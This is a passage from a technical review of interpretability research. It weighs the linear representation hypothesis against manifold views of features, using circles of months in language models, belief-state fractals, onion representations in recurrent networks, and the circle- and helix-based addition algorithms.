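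They also looked for values between the corners of the heptagon by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and projecting its activations onto the plane of the weekdays. The late version of each day moved towards the next day, and the early version towards the previous one. This is better evidence for a continuous feature than the heptagon alone, although it comes from one layer and one kind of phrase.

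The test is purely statistical, so an irreducible circle may not help the model perform the task a researcher is studying. GPT-2 has a circle of months, but it solved only 10 of the 144 month-addition problems that Engels and colleagues gave it, fewer than the 12 expected from random guessing.

### Distances along a curve

If the months lie on a loop, does the distance between two points on it mean anything? Modell and colleagues give conditions under which it does. They start from their hypothesis that values and unit vectors match continuously and one-to-one. They then assume that, for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine between the vectors $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$ depends only on the distance $d$ between the values:

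$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g(d^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. For small $d$, $g(d^2)$ is about $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, so

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$$

The length of each short step in activation space is then the same multiple of the distance between the corresponding values. Adding up these steps gives their theorem, that the length of a whole path in activation space is also that multiple of the length of the corresponding path between the values.

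On the toy circle, the cosine between months $d$ apart is $\cos(30°d)$, or roughly $1 - 0.137\,d^2$ for small $d$. The multiple is therefore $\sqrt{0.274} = 0.52$ per month, and twelve months add up to the circle's circumference, 6.28. The straight line from June to December has length 2, but the distance along the curve is 3.14. The theorem is about distances along the manifold, so the cosine between two far-apart points can be a misleading measure of them.

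Modell and colleagues tried this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. They then measured the distance between years as the difference in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. Colours fitted a circle of hues less well.

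The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any curve with the years in order will match some rescaling of time perfectly, and the researchers chose the logarithm after unscaled calendar time had failed to match. The result is still some evidence, because the rescaling is simple and has a plausible explanation (people write more about recent years). For the text embeddings, they also had to project onto the first few principal components to get a match, although the components they dropped often showed clear structure of their own.

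### Why text would produce circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why a network trained to predict text would put the months on a loop, by deriving the loop from word counts.

They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. The relevant matrix is approximately

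$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers that $M$ merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each one supplies a coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

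Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Take January, April, July and October, with made-up values of 1 for a month with itself, 0.4 for months a quarter-year apart and 0.2 for opposite months:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

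Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves:

| Wave | January | April | July | October | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Cosine, one cycle a year | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine, one cycle a year | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
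| Two cycles a year | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant wave and leaves the cosine and sine with the largest eigenvalues. Scaling each wave to length one and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.8}$ puts January at (0.63, 0), April at (0, 0.63), July at (−0.63, 0) and October at (0, −0.63). The four months lie on a circle in calendar order.

The remaining wave adds a third coordinate, which is 0.32 for January and July and −0.32 for April and October, so the circle bends into a saddle-shaped curve. Modell and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in Mistral 7B's representations of the months.

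Changing the numbers in $M$ changes the eigenvalues but not the waves. The yearly pair has a larger eigenvalue than the faster wave whenever neighbouring months occur together more often than opposite ones, as they do here (0.4 against 0.2). If different months had no connection, every entry off the diagonal would be zero, all the eigenvalues would be equal, and the months would be at right angles to one another. The same calculation can therefore produce a flat circle, separate directions or anything in between, depending on how quickly the association between months fades with distance.

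Years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for associations that fade exponentially, an assumption that fits Wikipedia well, and again get waves, but along an open curve. Their theory also predicts that plotting the years on any two principal components gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced when one sine wave drives the horizontal axis and another the vertical. They tested this prediction for the first time and found the curves in embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

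In one experiment, they erased every month-with-month entry from $M$, trained 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words, and still got the months in a circle. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) This seems to contradict the derivation, but they explain that a great many words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and these associations are enough to put the months back in order. A handful of strongly seasonal words was sufficient, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't work. The circle therefore reflects how a large part of the vocabulary varies over the year, and 144 entries among hundreds of millions hardly affect it.

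*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. Musicians can transpose or invert a chord. If these operations don't change the statistics of chords in music, the theory predicts that learned chord embeddings contain the circle of fifths.

The proofs apply to word embeddings, where each word has one vector. Karkada and colleagues find that the predicted shapes closely match those in large language models, but a transformer also adjusts its vectors to the context, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory also explains why the shapes form without showing that networks use them, so a network could learn a circle from word counts and never compute anything by rotating it.

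### Shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

To see how common such shapes are, Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that vary one quantity at a time, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and ran PCA on the results. Some of what they found:

| Concept | Prompt | Number of prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | Line |
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | Line |
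| Day of the week | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | Circle |
| Year | "The date is [year]" | 199 | Helix |
| Colour | "The hex code … is for the color" | about 900 | Paraboloid |
| Place | "The geographical coordinates … are in the country of" | about 4,000 | Branching tree |

"Line" here means a single open strand, which can curve. On the bowl-shaped paraboloid, hue runs around the bowl and lightness is the other dimension.

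It would be fair to object that this procedure could hardly have failed. If temperature is the only thing that differs between 150 prompts, most of the variance among their activations has to come from temperature. If nearby temperatures also give similar activations, the main components will be smooth waves, by the argument just given, and a plot of them will show a curve. (Averaging many prompts for each temperature would make the curve smoother still. Bhalla and colleagues ran PCA on individual prompts and used averages only for their interventions.)

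Such a plot can be weak evidence, as the four months show. If we replace 0.4 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.05, the months are almost at right angles, so four separate directions would describe them well. But the yearly waves still have the largest eigenvalues, 0.95 each against 0.85 for the faster wave, so a plot of the first two components still shows a perfect circle. The difference appears only in how much of the variance the plot leaves out, as it did for the toy months.

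A smooth curve on the first two or three components is weak evidence for a low-dimensional manifold unless the omitted components are small. The objection applies less to Engels and colleagues, because their calendar clusters came from SAEs trained on general text, although they did choose the components that showed the circles most clearly. Bhalla and colleagues answer it with interventions. When they moved an activation along a curve, Llama's output changed smoothly. Another answer is to derive the expected shape before examining the activations.

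### A shape predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained on artificial data from hidden Markov models. These are simple machines that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the machine but sees only its tokens can't be sure which state it is in. The best they can do is assign a probability to each state, and Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state.

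One of their machines endlessly repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random digit. Before seeing anything, an observer gives each step a probability of 1/3 of being next. Then a 1 arrives. It can't have come from the first step. It always comes from the second and half the time from the third, so the second is twice as likely to have produced it. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the cycle starts again. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, the update is

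$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

When a machine has three hidden states, each belief about which state it is in is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise for a machine called Mess3 form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues computed this fractal from the machine alone, then trained a transformer on the machine's output. When they fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the belief states, the fractal appeared in a two-dimensional subspace.

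A linear map with enough freedom can produce shapes that aren't in the activations, so "Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" includes controls for this. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still produced the fractal on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so it didn't come from the architecture.

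Shai and colleagues also tested whether a transformer represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. In the repeating machine, an observer who has seen "01" and one who has seen "10" both expect 0 and 1 equally, but they hold different beliefs and make different predictions about later tokens. The researchers trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). They had to combine activations from all layers to see this, since the last layer can discard information that doesn't affect the next token.

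This is the most convincing case of a predicted shape, though proponents of sparse directions could point out that a belief over three states is a sum of three directions, one for each state, with the probabilities as strengths. But a list of those directions leaves out the fractal, which is formed by the combinations of strengths that can occur. Three strengths that always add up to 1 also aren't sparse or independent, and Engels and colleagues count belief states as a clear case of a feature that needs several dimensions.

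A fractal also isn't a manifold, because a manifold must look like ordinary flat space up close and a fractal has more detail at every scale. The branching tree of places fails this test at its branches, and the twelve months are separate points. This may be what Bhalla and colleagues mean when they admit that the term "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope. Their definition assumes smooth manifolds, so their theorems don't automatically cover these cases. Modell and colleagues' definition of a feature allows for trees and separate points, but their result about path lengths is useful only where there are continuous paths. The weaker claim that holds for all the examples is that related values sit in a structured, low-dimensional arrangement that reflects how they are related.

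### Positions stored by size

Circles, helices and fractals still fit part of the linear picture, because each feature has a subspace that a linear map can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks whose features lack such a subspace. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time into a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

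Large networks, with 512 or more dimensions, gave each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest, with 48 or 64, used the same directions for every position and marked the position by size. In simplified form, the sequence "c, a, b" becomes

$$h = E_c + 0.1\,E_a + 0.01\,E_b$$

where $E_a$ is the vector for the symbol "a". To read it back, the network finds the symbol that dominates, which is "c", outputs it and subtracts it. Then "a" dominates, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

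The amount of $E_a$ in the state is 1, 0.1 or 0.01 for the three positions, so a linear probe can't isolate the second position, whose value lies between the other two. The onion encoding still suits the small networks because it needs only 30 directions, whereas a separate direction for every symbol in every position would require 270 in a 64-dimensional space.

Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the state to try to change one stored token, then counting how often the network produced the intended sequence.

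| What the edit assumes | 64 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| An onion | 87% | 89% | 94% |

At 64 dimensions, only the onion edit works. At 1,024 dimensions it still succeeds 94% of the time, even though those networks have a separate subspace for each position. A successful onion edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The case that the small networks use one also depends on the failure of the linear edits.

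Onion representations also fit the manifold view poorly. The state is still a sum with one term per position, as in an additive mixture, but all the terms share one subspace rather than occupying the nearly orthogonal subspaces that Engels and colleagues propose. It's unclear how much this matters for language models. An onion's contents can be read only in order, which suits few tasks besides repeating a list, and Csordás and colleagues didn't look for one in transformers. They suspect that large models could be under similar pressure, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

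## What would count against either view

In their most general forms, neither the LRH nor the manifold view rules out much. Victor Veitch, who co-wrote the best-known formal account of the LRH, recalls in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he soon stopped trying to decide whether the hypothesis is true and started asking what it means. The same question applies to the manifold view.

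### Why reconstruction can't settle it

Activation space is itself flat, so any curve in it lies in some flat subspace. Someone who finds a curved feature can therefore always say that the network stores it linearly, but in more dimensions.

Enough directions will also approximate any curve. Suppose $n$ SAE latents point at even intervals around a flat circle of radius 1, and only one may be active at a time. The average squared error is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, which is 2.3% of the squared length for twelve latents and 0.1% for 58. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers the extreme case of an SAE with one direction for every data point, which would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. He also imagines a network that represents three shapes in three colours, using three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE might instead learn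 nine directions, one for each combination, and reconstruct the activations just as well.

The manifold view can avoid refutation in a similar way, since its additive mixture covers every sparse description. Evidence can refute only narrower claims about how a network represents a particular feature or how many features have a given shape.

### Which versions of the LRH do circles refute?

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak LRH, which says that some or many features are directions, from a strong one, which says that all or the vast majority are. He thinks the evidence for the weak version is good and the strong version is speculative. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample isn't one of the "some". Representing the months as a circle refutes "all" but not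 "the vast majority", and testing the latter requires agreeing on whether the months are one feature or twelve.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) draw a different distinction, between three meanings of "linear representation". The table applies these meanings and several others to a flat circle of months.

| Version | Claim | Effect of a flat circle |
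|---|---|---|
| Weak LRH | Some or many features are directions | None |
| Strong LRH | All, or the vast majority, are directions | Refutes "all" |
| Subspace form | Changing a concept always moves the vector along the same line | Refutes it for "next month" |
| Measurement form | A linear probe can read the concept | Refutes it for "has 31 days", not for "is June" |
| Intervention form | Adding one fixed vector changes the concept and leaves others alone | Refutes it for "next month" |
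| Linear subspace hypothesis | All information about a concept lies in a flat subspace | None |
| Olah's linearity | Features add, and a stronger feature has a longer vector | None |

To see why the intervention form fails, take the vector that leads from June to July and add it to December. With December at $(1, 0)$ and the months 30 degrees apart, the vector is $(0.134, -0.5)$ and the result is $(1.134, -0.5)$, which points almost exactly at November. The vector that moves June forward moves December back. (Park and colleagues define their forms only for concepts with two values, such as male and female, so "next month" asks more of them than they claim.)

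*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests the linear subspace hypothesis by erasing a subspace and measuring how much information about the concept remains. Erasure removed most of the information about verbal number (singular or plural) and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. A circular representation of the months would also pass this test, because erasing the plane that contains the circle would erase the information about the month.

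Olah considers the last version in the table the important one. He expects most interpretability methods to need little change if features have several dimensions. But if features don't add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret weights reopen. By his standard, the onion representations in small recurrent networks threaten the LRH more than circles do, because they don't scale in this way. Shrinking a symbol's vector in an onion representation moves the symbol to a later position instead of making it weaker.

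### Reading vectors and steering vectors

Park and colleagues also prove that their three forms are connected. A language model's final step gives each possible next word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the last activation vector for the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is a fixed vector for the word. Dividing two of these probabilities gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

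If every such pair of words differs by a positive multiple of one vector $g$, then $\lambda(x) \cdot g$ measures gender. The subspace form therefore implies the measurement form.

Steering a concept can require a different vector from the one used to read it. To change gender and nothing else, we need a vector $s$ with $s \cdot g > 0$ and $s \cdot l = 0$, where $l$ is the corresponding vector for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether a word is English or French. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $l = (1, 1)$. Adding $g$ to $\lambda(x)$ would raise the odds of female words and French words by the same amount. Adding $s = (1, -1)$ would change only gender.

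The two can be reconciled by measuring angles differently. A causal inner product, $\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top M v$, uses a matrix $M$ that makes independent concepts perpendicular. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives $g^\top M l = 0$ and $Mg = (1, -1) = s$. Park and colleagues prove that this always happens when there are enough independent concepts: $M$ turns each reading vector into the matching steering vector. They estimate $M$ from the model's word vectors, on the assumption that learning whether a random word is French says almost nothing about its gender.

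A new inner product is needed because training doesn't determine one. If we apply an invertible matrix $A$ to every $\gamma(y)$ and its inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$ to every $\lambda(x)$, the dot products between the two sets of vectors stay the same, and so do the probabilities, but the angles between word vectors can change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so the ordinary angle between two concepts at this stage needn't mean anything.

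In the language model LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, dispute that this is evidence about concepts, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Whitening, which rescales the space so that vectors vary equally in every direction, can also make vectors nearly perpendicular.

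Lee and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that the proofs apply only to the last layer because they start from the formula for next-word probabilities. The same is true of several other proofs that people cite for the LRH. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch, so for now the proofs are weak support for SAEs or probes in the middle of a network.

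### Black and white, mine and yours

How a feature is defined can also decide the result. Lee and colleagues' best example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but by the fourth layer they were 99% accurate at telling the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's.

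Suppose the network stores $s = 1$ for "mine" and $s = -1$ for "yours", and separately stores $t = 1$ on Black's turn and $t = -1$ on White's. A piece is black when $st = 1$, which happens when it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ can separate these two cases from the other two, even though $s$ and $t$ together determine the colour. A researcher who looked only for a linear representation of colour would therefore have reported a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

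This kind of redefinition could rescue the LRH from any failure. In the Othello case it was legitimate, because the new definition could have failed its own test and didn't. To keep later cases honest, Lee and colleagues want every claim to name a model, a location in it, a dataset and an exact feature. The feature counts as linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

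Here $h(x)$ is the activation, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. The claim that the network uses the representation is separate and requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

By this standard, the LRH can hold for some relations and not others. Lee and colleagues report that the relation between countries and capitals is linear in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, while the relation between companies and their chief executives isn't, apparently because those names appear together less often in training data. The definition is also not enough to distinguish circles from separate directions, since both pass the June probe and the circular probe.

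### Which representations count as the same?

Even an otherwise fully specified claim can be ambiguous about geometry. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that anyone making a claim about a representation must specify which changes to the activation space would leave the representation the same. A group is a set of changes that we can combine and undo. They consider three groups, each containing the one before.

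| Changes that make no difference | What they preserve | What the circle of months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths and angles | A circle of the same size |
| The same, plus uniform rescaling | Angles | A circle |
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifts | Straight lines and dimensions | An ellipse |

Under the third group, it is meaningful to say that the months lie in a plane, but not that they lie on a circle. It is also meaningful to say that one fixed map takes each month to the next and returns to the start after twelve steps, because stretching the circle only changes what the map looks like.

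The choice of group also affects the main dispute. An invertible linear map can turn any twelve linearly independent vectors into any other twelve. Under the third group, twelve perpendicular month vectors are the same representation as a loop that is almost flat but bends slightly into the other dimensions. Only a perfectly flat circle is still different. Saying that June is closer to July than to November requires one of the stricter groups, as does PCA, which needs distances to rank its components.

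Researchers can't always choose the group of transformations freely. An attention head compares two vectors, a query and a key, by their dot product. If we apply an invertible matrix to all the queries and its inverse transpose to all the keys, the model computes the same function, but the angles between keys can change. These angles therefore depend on the particular weights, and can differ between two models that behave identically. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't count against claims about circles there.

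Yao and colleagues find that well-known studies change group midway. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They added this vector to activations in one experiment and removed its direction from them in another. The vector's length matters only in the first. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues say the results are evidence for different claims.

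One reply is that the angles are real facts about the particular weights that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept this but want researchers to show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. Some structure doesn't need this check. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, every model with the same output probabilities has it too.

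### The order of the months

If angles in the residual stream mean something, the sparse view has to explain them. Mendel (2024), in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, imagines describing an activation space to someone who must then build one that works equally well. The description lists 100 million features and when each is active, and says that any nearly orthogonal directions can represent them. A space built this way would put June no closer to July than to November, losing any meaning carried by the angles between them.

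Providing the SAE's matrix of directions would restore the order of the months, but Mendel considers this cheating because nobody understands the numbers in that matrix any better than they understand the network's weights. Superposition therefore leaves the order unexplained, and he expects the same is true of many less visible arrangements.

Mendel allows that the description could include correlations between features. That may be enough to explain the circle of months, since Karkada and colleagues derive it from how often words occur together. In that case superposition needs an addition rather than a replacement. Mendel thinks a replacement is quite likely, and explains why the success of SAEs doesn't rule it out. In a space where sentences with similar meanings are close together, a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about boats and sentences about blue things. An SAE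 might find latents for "boat" and "blue" because the data form clusters, even if the network computes with positions in the space and has no such units.

His argument is convincing on what the sparse description leaves out, but less convincing on whether the network depends on it. GPT-2 represents the months in a ring, yet it still can't add months. To show that the order of the months on the ring matters, someone would have to scramble that order and see what the model gets wrong.

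### Three tests

We can compare the views by how briefly they describe the activations and whether they predict held-out values and the effects of new interventions. The results for the toy months, in a space with 4,096 dimensions, would be as follows.

| Test | Flat circle | Twelve perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed to store the directions | 8,192 | 49,152 |
| Effect of inserting the average of April, August and December | No month favoured | Those three favoured |
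| Error in predicting July to December from the other six | 0 | At least 1 |

The circle needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and the separate directions need twelve. Every extra dimension that the circle bends into takes another 4,096 numbers, so a loop through twelve dimensions needs as many numbers as the separate directions. The comparison is also fair only if both descriptions are equally accurate. If the activations include dates between the months and only one latent may be active, reaching an error of 0.1% takes 58 directions, or about 238,000 numbers. Three directions would be enough if two latents could be active at once, but then no latent would stand for a month, and the sparse description would no longer provide the readable list that makes it attractive. A shorter description of the months also wouldn't be enough to settle the comparison, because the same description has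 to cover everything else in the activation.

In the intervention test, April, August and December are 120 degrees apart on the circle, so they average to its centre, as do January, May and September. If the model uses the circle, inserting either average should give the same output, whereas with separate directions the outputs should differ. Engels and colleagues came close to this test when they moved Mistral 7B's representation of a weekday to points across the plane, including the centre. The answer depended on the angle, as expected for a circle. But they recorded only the model's top answer at each point, and this test requires the probabilities of all the months. Anyone running the test should also fix a simple map from months to activations beforehand, because a flexible enough non-linear map can make almost any algorithm fit.

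For the last test, if the months lie on a circle, January to June are enough to find the plane and the 30-degree rotation, and repeating the rotation gives the other six months exactly. If the months are perpendicular, July is at right angles to January through June, so any prediction built from those months is off by at least 1. A real network's representations of the months would probably fall somewhere in between. Leaving out only June would make the test much easier to pass, since almost any smooth representation puts June near May and July.

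Values between named days or months test the manifold view more directly. Olah suggests checking whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and Mistral 7B passed a similar test with "very late on Monday". It would have failed if "late" had moved every day by the same vector instead of moving each day towards the next. A single direction for lateness would then have explained the result, with no need for positions between the days.

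## How networks add: circles, lookup features and base-10 arithmetic

Addition is useful for comparing the two views because researchers have analyzed it both ways, sometimes in the same models. Some describe a network that adds by rotating positions on circles, while others describe a collection of narrow rules, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5".

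### Clocks

The work on circles began with one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo $p$, where sums wrap around to zero at $p$, much as hours start again after twelve. These networks generalise to new sums when they learn to place the numbers on circles. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how one of these networks computes with its circles, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the method the clock algorithm.

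The network gives the number $a$ the vector $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. It then adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ with two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

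The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

With only one circle, a little noise can change the answer. For $p = 59$, the value in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.994. Trained networks have several circles with different values of $k$ and add up the scores. One network in those experiments had circles with $k$ = 3, 17 and 44. If a clock used these three, the right answer would score 3 and the runner-up 1.94.

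Both identities multiply a term that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. A linear map can't compute this product, but attention can, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

### Pizzas

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with fixed attention weights, so that attention could only add the two vectors together. The network still put the numbers on circles and still learned to add, but by what they call the pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint of the two vectors:

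$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint depends only on $a+b$, apart from a possible change of sign. On the clock face, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs are at 90 degrees and the midpoint of 8 and 10 is at 270, so all three are on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

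Since both halves of a line stand for the same sum, the network has to ignore the sign. This takes an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The final scores are

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. The factor is zero when they are exactly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. When $p$ is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the right answer scores only 0.027.

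These errors distinguish the algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and for some values of $a-b$ it got every sum wrong. With three circles, it reached 91% because each circle fails on different input pairs. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with the same number of circles. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores on each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

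Changing the attention strength or width of a network can switch the network abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks use neither algorithm and arrange the numbers on lines or Lissajous-like curves.

The number vectors form circles in both the clock network and the pizza network, so plotting them doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

### The number helix

A language model can't treat every sum as if it wrapped around, because 42 and 142 are different answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the vectors for the numbers vary periodically, with strong components at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also lie roughly in order along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine these into what they call a generalized helix. They model the vector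 for $a$ as a matrix $C$ times the list

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \;\text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

A period of 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and a period of 10 gives the last digit. The period of 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base 10.

The short periods help separate the right answer from nearby numbers. 42 and 43 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. If the model scored answers on all four circles equally, as a clock would, the right answer would score 4 and a number one away would score 1.1. A number ten away would score 3.8, because it differs from the right answer only on the circle with period 100.

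A model could also ignore the circles and add numbers using their positions along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that circles are more accurate, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would make considerably more mistakes with the line alone, because the positions along it are noisy.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the one the helix gives for the right number. They measured how much this raised the right answer's score when done at the layer where it worked best. The table compares the helix with the model's actual vector for the right number, a PCA reconstruction of that vector from the same number of components, and a polynomial.

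| Task | Actual vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to having many adjustable coefficients. But PCA does better on the last three tasks, which suggests that the vectors contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

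Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. At some layers, a helix for $a+b$ described the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did.

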